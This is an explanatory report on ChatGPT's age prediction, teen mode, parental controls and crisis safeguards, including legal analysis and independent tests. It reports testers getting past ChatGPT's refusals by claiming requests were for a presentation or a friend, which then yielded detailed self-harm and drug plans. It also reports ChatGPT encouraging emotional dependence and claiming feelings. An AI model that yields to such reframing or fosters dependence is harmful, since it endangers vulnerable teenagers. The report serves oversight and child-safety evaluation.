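OpenAI announced its age-prediction project on 16 September 2025, the month after Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over their son's death. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) described a long-term system that would predict whether a user was over or under 18 and give minors a version of ChatGPT with age-appropriate rules. OpenAI expected that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. If the system was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 version, and adults would have a way to prove their age.

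OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, although SB 243 did not require age checks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) repeated the promise to use the safer version when a user's age was in doubt and said the EU would follow "in the coming weeks". Seven months later, SMARTmania's *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*, an article on a Czech technology site, reported that OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, still gave the same timeline for the EU. By November the page included instructions for verifying one's age in Italy, so the system has probably reached at least part of the EU.

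On 18 August 2026 OpenAI relaunched the teen mode as ChatGPT for Teens. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026), users are enrolled automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

### The signals

In January, OpenAI listed four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. The current help page adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI has not said how much weight each signal carries.

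Each signal is weak by itself, so a prediction has to combine many of them. For example, an account that is inactive during school hours and used for algebra questions at four in the afternoon may belong to a ninth-grader, a maths tutor or a parent helping with homework.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) published its rules for combining clues about age. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find Reddit posts by teenagers aged 13 to 17, and instructed it to sort the clues by strength. A direct statement of age was enough by itself. Without one, the model needed either a very strong clue from teenage life plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues, such as homework, prom or trouble with classmates. Slang and emotional tone counted as weak clues and were never enough to classify a post. The study used the results only to screen posts and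 did not treat them as verified ages.

### When an adult's account moves into the teen mode

OpenAI updates its prediction over time, so it can move an account into the teen mode even if the user entered an adult's birth date and has used the ordinary version for months. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. Adults who don't mind the teen restrictions can ignore the prompt.

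How OpenAI treats uncertain cases is less clear. In both announcements, it promised to use the under-18 version when information was incomplete, but that promise is not on the current help page. The page describes moving users to that version after OpenAI predicts that they "may be" under 18. OpenAI evidently does not apply the original promise literally, since doing so would put nearly every new adult account in the under-18 version for lack of history. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media, accounts with an adult's birth date started in the ordinary version and stayed there. A stated adult age therefore seems to count as enough information until something outweighs it.

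OpenAI also misclassifies some teenagers as adults. Its *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* includes advice for parents whose teenager's account was wrongly moved to the adult version. Only the teenager, not a parent, can verify the teenager's age, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so.

### The appeal through Persona

An adult in the teen mode can appeal through Persona, the identity-verification company that Character.AI also uses. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. In Italy it may ask for both. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the ID number, but their name, birth date and photo must be visible.

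Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of verification. OpenAI says it never receives either one. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction. If this indicates that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections.

In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast and simple way to restore full access. According to its November help page, however, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the ordinary version can verify their age at any time. For everyone else, whether the option is available depends on the account. A bug in the mobile apps was also showing the option to people who could not use it.

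Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This keeps adults from being misclassified again, but it also lets a minor who fools the check once avoid age prediction permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), an opinion article by a RAND researcher, describes how children got past face scans on the gaming platform Roblox. One boy drew wrinkles and stubble on his face with a marker, and the software classified him as over 21.

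### Reported errors

OpenAI has published no error rates. The only figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Journal found that the system had "at one point" classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week, so that rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

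The 12% figure does not show how many adults the system restricted by mistake, or whether it still misses minors at that rate. It is also unclear which minors OpenAI counted. If the sample included teenagers who had given their true age and were therefore easy to classify, the system must have missed more than 12% of those who lied.

In 2026, testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that they sent 982 prompts over a week, with references to middle school, puberty, homework, driving licences and dependence on parents for transport. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies but did not switch any of the accounts to teen mode.

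A test longer than a week might have had a different result, because the system relies partly on the age of an account and its patterns of use. But a statement like "I'm 13" doesn't need weeks of context. The rule for screening Reddit posts would have immediately classed its writer as a teenager. OpenAI may be cautious because adults write fiction in a child's voice and parents type questions on a child's behalf. If so, the company could at least ask the user to confirm their age.

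The evidence that adults are wrongly restricted consists of complaints. In early 2026 TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teen mode and considered the appeal an invasion of privacy. Complaints show that the error occurs but not how often, because satisfied users have no reason to complain.

### Why fewer missed minors means more restricted adults

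An age-prediction model typically gives each account a score, such as an estimated probability that the user is a minor. The company then restricts every account that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and 900 to adults. The error rates in the table are illustrative and do not describe ChatGPT.

| | Restrict at a score of 0.7 or more | Restrict at a score of 0.3 or more |
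|---|---|---|
| Minors missed (assumed rate) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Adults wrongly restricted (assumed rate) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| All accounts restricted | 88 | 225 |
| Adults' share of restricted accounts | 20% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold protects 20 more minors and restricts 117 more adults. Reducing one error increases the other because minors' and adults' scores overlap. A 17-year-old revising for exams at midnight and a 19-year-old student doing the same may both score 0.5, so no threshold would separate them. OpenAI would treat both as adults at a threshold of 0.7 and both as minors at 0.3. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs a better model or more information about its users.

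OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt amounts to a low threshold for treating a user as a minor. The best argument for this is that mistakes about adults are easier to correct. An adult who is wrongly restricted knows it and can take a selfie to prove their age, while a minor whom the system misses probably won't complain, and the parents may not know. This argument depends on the appeal working for every adult who needs it.

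### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

The consequences of each error also depend on what the adult version contains. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) gave December as the planned start and noted that, only a month before Altman's announcement, OpenAI had promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, later confirmed a launch in the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* explained that age prediction would both protect minors and make the adult mode possible.

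Any minor the system mistook for an adult could have accessed the erotica in the adult version. Altman had spoken of "verified" adults, and checking a selfie or ID for each of them would have made the accuracy of the prediction less important. But the Journal's sources treated the 12% error rate as a way for minors to get access, which suggests that OpenAI meant to admit users based on the prediction.

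OpenAI appointed a council of eight experts on wellbeing and AI, who unanimously opposed the planned "adult mode", Keegan reported in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to access adult mode.

OpenAI postponed the mode again at the start of March 2026, saying that other work mattered to more users. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. It had by then delayed the mode twice in five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Some employees had also questioned whether the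 product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the risk to the company's reputation outweighed the profit.

OpenAI's stated reason did not mention age prediction, but Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media recalled in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that reports at the time had listed the failure to identify enough teenagers as one of the causes. In September 2026, the adult-content mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still refused to write erotica.

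### Research on inferring age from text

In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and found no clear data on the accuracy of age inference, their term for age prediction. They judged that it offers a low level of assurance. Three studies from 2026 show what makes age prediction difficult, though none tested OpenAI's system.

In the study closest to real use, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or gender, then used an open-weights model, Llama 3.3, to infer those facts from the rest. They scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model gives people the wrong label or misses people the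 label fits. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender but only 0.51 for age bracket. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over, partly because it treated contemporary interests as a sign of youth.

The participants were all adults, so the study cannot show how many minors such a model would miss. OpenAI can also use the statements that the researchers removed. But a model that classifies older people as young would tend to restrict adults by mistake.

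In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested methods for detecting whether a chatbot user is under 18. They created 8,328 artificial conversations in Chinese. None of the 1,665 test conversations stated the user's age directly. Half had minors as users, and the adults in the other half included university students and people preparing for professional exams, who are easy to mistake for schoolchildren. The best method required a language model to check whether each clue described the user, so that a mother's question about her son's exam did not count as evidence that she was a minor. The model also had to support its answer with quotes from the conversation and compare the case with similar ones.

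This method found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. The 94% figure depends on the even split between minors and adults. The results imply that the method wrongly labelled about 6% of adults as minors. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the method would identify 90 of them and restrict about 56 adults, so only 62% of the restricted accounts would belong to minors.

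When Zhang and colleagues tested the method without the comparison cases and other context, it found 92% of minors but misclassified more adults. In the same population of 1,000, that version would identify two more minors and restrict about 70 more adults. The task is also hard for people. Fifty adult readers judged 40 conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 73% of the time on average. On borderline cases, they did little better than chance.

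When the evidence was insufficient, the system labelled the speaker as not a minor. The researchers stress that this label means only that the conversation did not indicate the speaker was a minor, not that the speaker is a verified adult.

Teenagers can also sound like adults without trying to deceive anyone. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six AI models could match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, hedged style. Claude Fable 5 matched that answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, while DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42. When the models had to estimate the age without being given the three options, the best one came close to the teenager's true age in only a third of trials.

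Lee chose the three texts because they defied stereotypes, so the results do not show how often models misjudge teenagers. But students often write formally for a teacher, and many bring that writing to ChatGPT, so a system that relied heavily on style could miss teenagers who use the chatbot mostly for school. The hours and topics of their conversations might still reveal their age.

### Does a prediction count as knowledge?

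SB 243's extra protections apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor. Acting on a high score looks a lot like knowledge. By then OpenAI has changed the user's service and sent an email about it, so it could hardly argue in court that it had never considered the user's age.

However, the company also restricts accounts on suspicion. At the lower threshold in the example, 60% of the restricted accounts belong to adults, so it would be strange to say that OpenAI "knows" these users are minors. A court that treated every restriction as proof of knowledge would also give companies a reason to restrict fewer accounts. A prediction alone therefore probably doesn't meet a strict actual-knowledge standard, though a high score probably meets a standard based on what the company had reason to know.

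If a user verifies their age through Persona and their birth date shows they are 16, OpenAI clearly has actual knowledge that they are a minor. For users already in the teen mode, actual knowledge matters mainly when the mode fails to provide something the statute requires, such as a break reminder, and the family has to prove that the duty applied.

Mistaking a minor for an adult is more serious than the reverse, because the minor then gets none of the extra protections. Only the crisis duties, which cover users of any age, still apply. Under a rule that applies only when the developer actually knows a user is a minor, a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may already have been owed no duty, and in that case the wrong prediction doesn't remove one.

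But a prediction should not override what OpenAI has learned about a user's age in other ways. If a teenager signed up with a true birth date and OpenAI later moved the account to the adult version by mistake, OpenAI would still have the true date in its records. It would also still have any age signal it had received from an app store, which will count as actual knowledge under California's AB 1043.

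The accounts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test raise the hardest case. A real 13-year-old with such an account could argue that OpenAI knew her age because she had told ChatGPT and its reply had included it. OpenAI could respond, as it might in the lawsuit over Mathias Habib's death, that no employee had read the chat and that software can repeat a number without the company knowing it is true. This defense would be much weaker under a willful-disregard or reason-to-know standard, because OpenAI designed the system that processed her statement and left the account unchanged.

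### Watching everyone or asking everyone for ID

Age prediction covers every account whose user has not verified their age, including those of adults whom nobody suspects of being minors. OpenAI examines when these people use ChatGPT and what they discuss, which may include their health, marriage or faith. Lueks and colleagues consider this very invasive. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they examined. A model that can estimate age from such records can also be adapted to estimate gender or nationality. Users can object by email or, if the option is available to them, ask OpenAI to stop predicting their age by verifying it with Persona, which is also intrusive.

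Supporters of age prediction can reply that the main alternative, an ID check for everyone, would collect more personal data. OpenAI already has users' conversations and login times, but not a billion faces and passports. In the example with 1,000 accounts, the lower threshold gives 135 of the 900 adults a reason to send Persona a selfie or document, while a universal check would require one from all 900. The NYU Stern Center accepts that official IDs and biometrics are more reliable, but warns that they give companies sensitive data, which smaller chatbot firms may be tempted to make money from.

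Relying only on the birth date a user enters would protect everyone's privacy better, but teenagers who lie about their age would miss the protections for minors. Parents cannot reliably protect these teenagers instead. In the RAND survey cited in the Los Angeles Times article, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and almost two-thirds of those who had done so had told nobody.

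EU law gives some support to both sides. Lueks and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to process extra personal data to determine whether a user is a minor, and that requiring documents for every online service would usually be disproportionate where the risk is low. Riskier uses, such as access to adult content, can justify stricter checks. Under the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms, a provider should choose the least intrusive of several comparably effective methods.

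Without error rates, no one can judge whether age prediction is comparably effective. The NYU Stern Center called for outside audits in October 2025, before the system was running. An auditor could not rely on Persona's results alone, because wrongly restricted adults have a reason to appeal and undetected minors do not. To measure how many minors the system misses, the auditor would need a separate sample of users whose ages it had established independently.

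## ChatGPT's teen mode and parental controls

OpenAI treats a ChatGPT user as a minor if the user states an age under 18 or the company predicts it. The user keeps the same account, but OpenAI gives the model stricter rules for its answers and changes some of the app's default settings. Parents can also use optional parental controls to manage settings and receive safety alerts once they and their teenager link accounts.

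### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced the parental controls first. It previewed them on 2 September 2025, the month after the Raines sued (eWeek, *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month*), and launched them on 29 September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking a parent's account to a teenager's also added protections that reduced graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Until age prediction was ready, OpenAI considered the controls the most effective way for parents to get a teenager into its teen mode. Many teenagers' protection therefore depended on whether their parents knew they used ChatGPT.

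By December, OpenAI also applied content protections to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up. That month it published its principles for answering users aged 13 to 17, and in January 2026 it began using age prediction to find minors who had claimed to be adults. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for teenagers. Parents could now turn on Study Mode, which guides students through a problem with questions and hints.

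OpenAI brought these measures together as ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, The Next Web reported. It is a mode of the ordinary app, available on free and paid personal plans. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists several additions:

- homework reminders, which direct teenagers to Study Mode if they seem to want a shortcut on an assignment;
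- Study Hours, a schedule that a teenager or parent can set for new chats to start in Study Mode;
- stricter rules against romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, and implying that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness;
- reminders to check images for private or sensitive information before uploading them;
- an introduction to the learning and safety features for teenagers, and alerts to linked parents about possible eating disorders.

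### How the model should answer a teenager

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI announced under-18 principles for it in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, based on four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support offline, avoid talking down to them or treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

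The principles call for extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says the model should balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy for adults. *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) says that for teenagers, protection comes before autonomy when there is a safety risk.

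If a 16-year-old asks ChatGPT to play her boyfriend, it should refuse, even if the scene is mild and she says it is for a short story. The limits apply to fictional, historical and educational requests too. If a boy asks how to hide his drinking from his parents, ChatGPT should refuse and encourage him to seek support from someone he trusts. OpenAI also published an example in which ChatGPT refuses to help a teenager with an extreme change in appearance.

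Because the limits also cover fiction, a drama student may be unable to rehearse a love scene with ChatGPT. If fiction were exempt, any teenager could avoid the limits by calling a request a story.

The August 2026 rules also cover how the chatbot talks about itself. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared how models treated simulated teenagers and simulated adults, and its results suggest that a general-purpose model may need such rules. The models claimed personal thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults, and undermined the user's other relationships 6.7 points more often. Because the users were simulated, the comparison cannot show how ChatGPT's teen mode affects real teenagers.

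OpenAI describes the principles as intended behaviour, so publishing them does not guarantee that the model follows them. Knutsson notes that earlier versions of the Model Spec banned excessive agreeableness, but the models kept mirroring users in harmful ways.

### Default settings for teenagers

OpenAI does not show ads to teenagers on any plan, although adults may see them on the free and Go plans. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, safe search hides explicit links from teenagers by default. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take a break during long sessions and also reminds them that they are using AI. OpenAI's announcements do not specify how often these reminders appear.

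Other defaults are less protective. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, is on for teenagers with linked accounts in most places. OpenAI may also use their chats to improve its models unless a parent turns this off. Eligible teenagers in the United States can connect Apple Health data and medical records. The feature is on by default, but the teenager has to choose and authorise each source.

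OpenAI argues that memory lets teenagers continue long learning projects and can help the chatbot avoid reinforcing harmful patterns. This is reasonable, because without memory a chatbot cannot take a troubling conversation into account the next day. However, remembering months of private conversations may also encourage the kind of attachment that Garcia and other parents described. California's stricter law of 2026 will set its own default limits for minors.

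### What a linked parent can change

Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept, so a teenager can decline by ignoring the invitation. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, but a parent can link to several teenagers. The table shows the settings that OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed in October 2026.

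| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Extra filtering of graphic content, role-play, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals |
| Memory | On, except in some regions | Use of saved memories to personalise answers |
| Model improvement | On | Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models |
| Voice mode | On | Spoken conversations |
| Image generation | On | Creating and editing images |
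| Health | On where available | Connections to health data |
| Network access and cloud browser | On | Internet access for code and for the browser in ChatGPT Work |
| Study Mode | Off | Whether new chats start in Study Mode |
| Study Hours | Off | Times when new chats start in Study Mode |
| Quiet hours | Off | Times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT |

While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see these settings but cannot change those the parent manages. The content filter is on by default, but every other default leaves a feature available or a restriction off. A parent who links an account and changes nothing will get safety alerts but will have set no limit on when the teenager uses ChatGPT.

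Quiet hours are the strictest control, but they apply to an account rather than a device. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI designed the teen mode this way so that an adult and a teenager could share a device and each get the right version. A teenager can therefore avoid quiet hours by opening a second account with a false birth date, at least until someone notices.

Parents cannot read their teenager's ChatGPT conversations or see real-time activity. The controls also lack a usage report like Character.AI's, which showed parents how long a teenager chatted and with which characters. OpenAI's approach protects teenagers who ask about sexuality or abuse at home and might be in danger if a parent read the chat. But parents may not learn from the controls that their child is becoming dependent on ChatGPT unless they receive a safety alert.

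A parent can turn off the extra filtering of sensitive content, but OpenAI's other teen protections stay on. The teenager cannot turn the filter off while the accounts are linked but can unlink them at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. Teen mode should stay on, because it depends on the user's age category, not the link.

The controls therefore work best when the teenager accepts supervision. They do little for a teenager who hides the account or refuses to link it, even if that teenager is in greater danger. At launch and in its July and August 2026 announcements, OpenAI did not say how many families had linked accounts.

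### What happens at 18

OpenAI is gradually starting to move users to the adult version of ChatGPT automatically when it identifies them as 18 or older. It notifies the user and any linked parent about a week ahead. When the move happens, the teen protections turn off, the link ends and the parent's alerts stop. Quiet hours and Study Hours set by the parent no longer apply, but other account settings stay the same.

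An 18-year-old can turn the sensitive content filter back on, but this restores only some of the earlier protections. A parent can also send a new invitation, which the user can refuse. Someone who relied on alerts to a parent during a mental health crisis at 17 therefore has to opt in again as an adult or name a trusted contact through a separate feature.

### Independent tests of teen accounts

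Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds in tests published in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls and the teen mode. They classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*. ChatGPT often gave warnings and hotline numbers but then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. When it refused, the testers got the information by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations. The December principles later addressed harmful requests presented as educational.

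The Youth AI Safety Institute, the Common Sense Media group whose age-prediction test OpenAI's system had failed, ran the main test of the current mode. It used more than 4,000 prompts on US accounts, about half before the August 2026 launch and half after. Testers used free and paid accounts registered at different ages, some of them linked to a parent. Psychiatrists helped decide which mental health prompts called for a referral to a crisis service and reviewed the quality of the answers.

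In early October the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children* reported that the institute urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixed the problems. ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the experts considered necessary, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). It also scored below the institute's required 95% on three of five severe harms, which the institute called "Red Lines", according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*.

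Some protections did work. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and romantic relationships. Its answers in crisis situations were generally shorter and better than before. It also declined to give weight-loss instructions without knowing the teenager's weight, though this safeguard depends on the teenager telling the truth.

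The chatbot was less consistent about emotional boundaries. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it validated the tester's feelings and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That answer seems to conflict with the August rule against encouraging emotional dependence, but a filter for romantic language or claims to feelings could miss it because it contains neither. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reported that ChatGPT still answered as if it had feelings, preferences and moods.

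OpenAI objected mainly to the test of safety alerts, in which new linked accounts produced none. It said alerts could begin only three hours after linking. The institute replied that only some of its accounts were within that period, and that OpenAI had confirmed before testing that the features were fully launched. OpenAI's objection may explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed crisis referrals or the friend-like replies, because ChatGPT can give a hotline number or set a boundary without a linked parent.

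The institute receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. Readers therefore have reason to examine its independence, though the funding would more plausibly have encouraged a lenient verdict on OpenAI than a harsh one. Its testers wrote the prompts to challenge the system, so the results cannot show how often real teenagers get a poor answer.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) offers a more detailed way to test such conversations. It covered 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations based on 106 scenarios. It scored harmful help separately from missed or late responses, and varied whether the simulated teenager disclosed less, declined help or objected to a safety limit. The researchers reached the models through APIs, with and without instructions about teenagers, and did not use ChatGPT's teen accounts. They would need to apply the method to those accounts to show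 whether OpenAI's protections last through a long conversation.

### How the teen mode compares with SB 243

OpenAI launched parental controls and published the under-18 principles before California's SB 243 took effect. The teen mode includes some form of each of the law's three protections for known minors, and OpenAI also applies the mode to users it predicts are minors.

ChatGPT's compliance with SB 243 is least certain on break reminders, which the law requires at least every three hours. In its current help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI describes reminders that "may encourage breaks" but does not promise a schedule. The institute found too few break reminders, but that does not by itself show a breach, because an hour-long conversation with no reminder could still comply.

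OpenAI's rules on sexual content go further than the law because the teen mode also excludes non-explicit romantic role-play. Parents who turn off the filter for sensitive content do not waive OpenAI's legal duties, because SB 243's protections do not depend on parental permission.

SB 243's provisions for known minors do not mention dieting, viral challenges, advertising or quiet hours. Voluntary safeguards in these areas can still create legal risk. The attorneys general who sued in October accuse OpenAI of deception about safety, and Siegel said the product fell short of OpenAI's own claims. If a court finds that OpenAI misled parents about its safeguards, arguing that SB 243 did not require them would be a weak defence.

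Study Mode, Study Hours and homework reminders address a different concern, that students will let ChatGPT do their work and learn less. In July 2026, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. There is also evidence that such features are needed. In the ImpactBench comparison, models offered steps to attempt independently 26.7 percentage points less often to simulated teenagers than to adults.

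The study features are easy to avoid. The institute's testers could select "Show me the answer" in Study Mode, or leave Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a prompt. According to OpenAI's help page, Study Hours only set how new chats begin and do not block access to ChatGPT. Parents therefore cannot rely on them to stop a teenager from copying answers, even when the feature works as designed.

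OpenAI could also cite the study tools and the ban on romantic language as evidence that ChatGPT for Teens falls outside New York's narrower definition of an AI companion. But OpenAI's help page also invites teenagers to bring everyday questions, and Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT moved beyond schoolwork.

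## How ChatGPT responds to a user in crisis

ChatGPT's crisis protocol applies to users of every age, while its teen mode works only if OpenAI identifies a user as a minor. Anyone who writes about suicide should get a supportive reply and hotline details. In the most serious cases, OpenAI's staff may also read the conversation and alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen. They can send an alert only if the user and that person agreed to this beforehand.

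### From the first message to human review

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Classifiers block replies that break these rules, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users.

If a user expresses suicidal intent, the model should also name a local service. In August 2025, the service was 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and findahelpline.com, an international directory, elsewhere. The app can also show a panel headed "Help is available" with the hotline's details, so a user may see the number even if the model doesn't mention it.

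OpenAI may also switch the conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that by October 2025, users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning got a faster reply from GPT-5 Instant instead.

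Switching models protects people who have chosen an older model with weaker safeguards, but a sudden change of tone may feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in the chatbot. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 Instant as the default and did not mention switching in its May 2026 announcements about crisis safeguards, so it is unclear how switching works now.

Separate automated monitoring systems use tools such as classifiers and reasoning models to flag conversations that may need a person's attention. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation, because software may detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. When the concern is suicide, OpenAI describes this review as a step towards alerting someone, but it describes no such step for adults who have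 not named a contact.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI began alerting the parents of teenagers with linked accounts in September 2025. On 7 May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose another adult to receive a similar alert. OpenAI's current instructions for parents and its *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* set out the main rules.

| | Linked parent or guardian | Trusted Contact |
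|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Teenagers and parents with linked accounts | Adults with a personal account |
| How it starts | One person invites and the other accepts; alerts are then on by default | The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week |
| Reasons for an alert | A serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account deactivated over violence | Talk of suicide that indicates a serious safety concern |
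| Human review | Before alerts about self-harm or eating; the process may differ for violence | Before every alert |
| What the message reveals | The type of concern, with sources of support where relevant | That the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, with advice on checking in |
| Access to the conversation | None | None |

Before OpenAI sends an adult's conversation to reviewers, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI's instructions for parents do not mention a similar warning for teenagers, who may therefore learn of an alert only when a parent talks to them about it.

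The warning lets adults tell a friend about a crisis in their own words. But it may also let someone who wants to hide a crisis prevent the alert, because users can remove a contact at any time.

OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour but has not published how often it does so. When OpenAI launched its alerts for parents, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that they were likely to arrive hours after a worrying conversation. Even an hour can be too long for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI tells users not to treat either feature as an emergency service.

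The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account or any training. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to find a private moment, listen, and ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. If contacts can't reach the person, it advises them to try another way or turn to someone else the person trusts. It also advises them to call emergency services if they think the person is in immediate danger.

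OpenAI's May announcement of Trusted Contact referred to users who might be harming themselves, but the later help page mentions only suicide. A user who describes self-injury without suicidal thoughts may therefore not trigger an alert, although California's SB 243 still requires a crisis referral for that user.

### When OpenAI may contact the police

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently from danger to the user. In August 2025 it said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was not reporting self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT were so private. Its April 2026 account of police referrals still covered only danger to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help, but the user has to call for it.

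OpenAI promised to do more for minors than for other users. In September 2025, its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* stated that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. When OpenAI launched parental controls later that month, it was still working out how and when it would contact the authorities. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not describe a case in which it would call.

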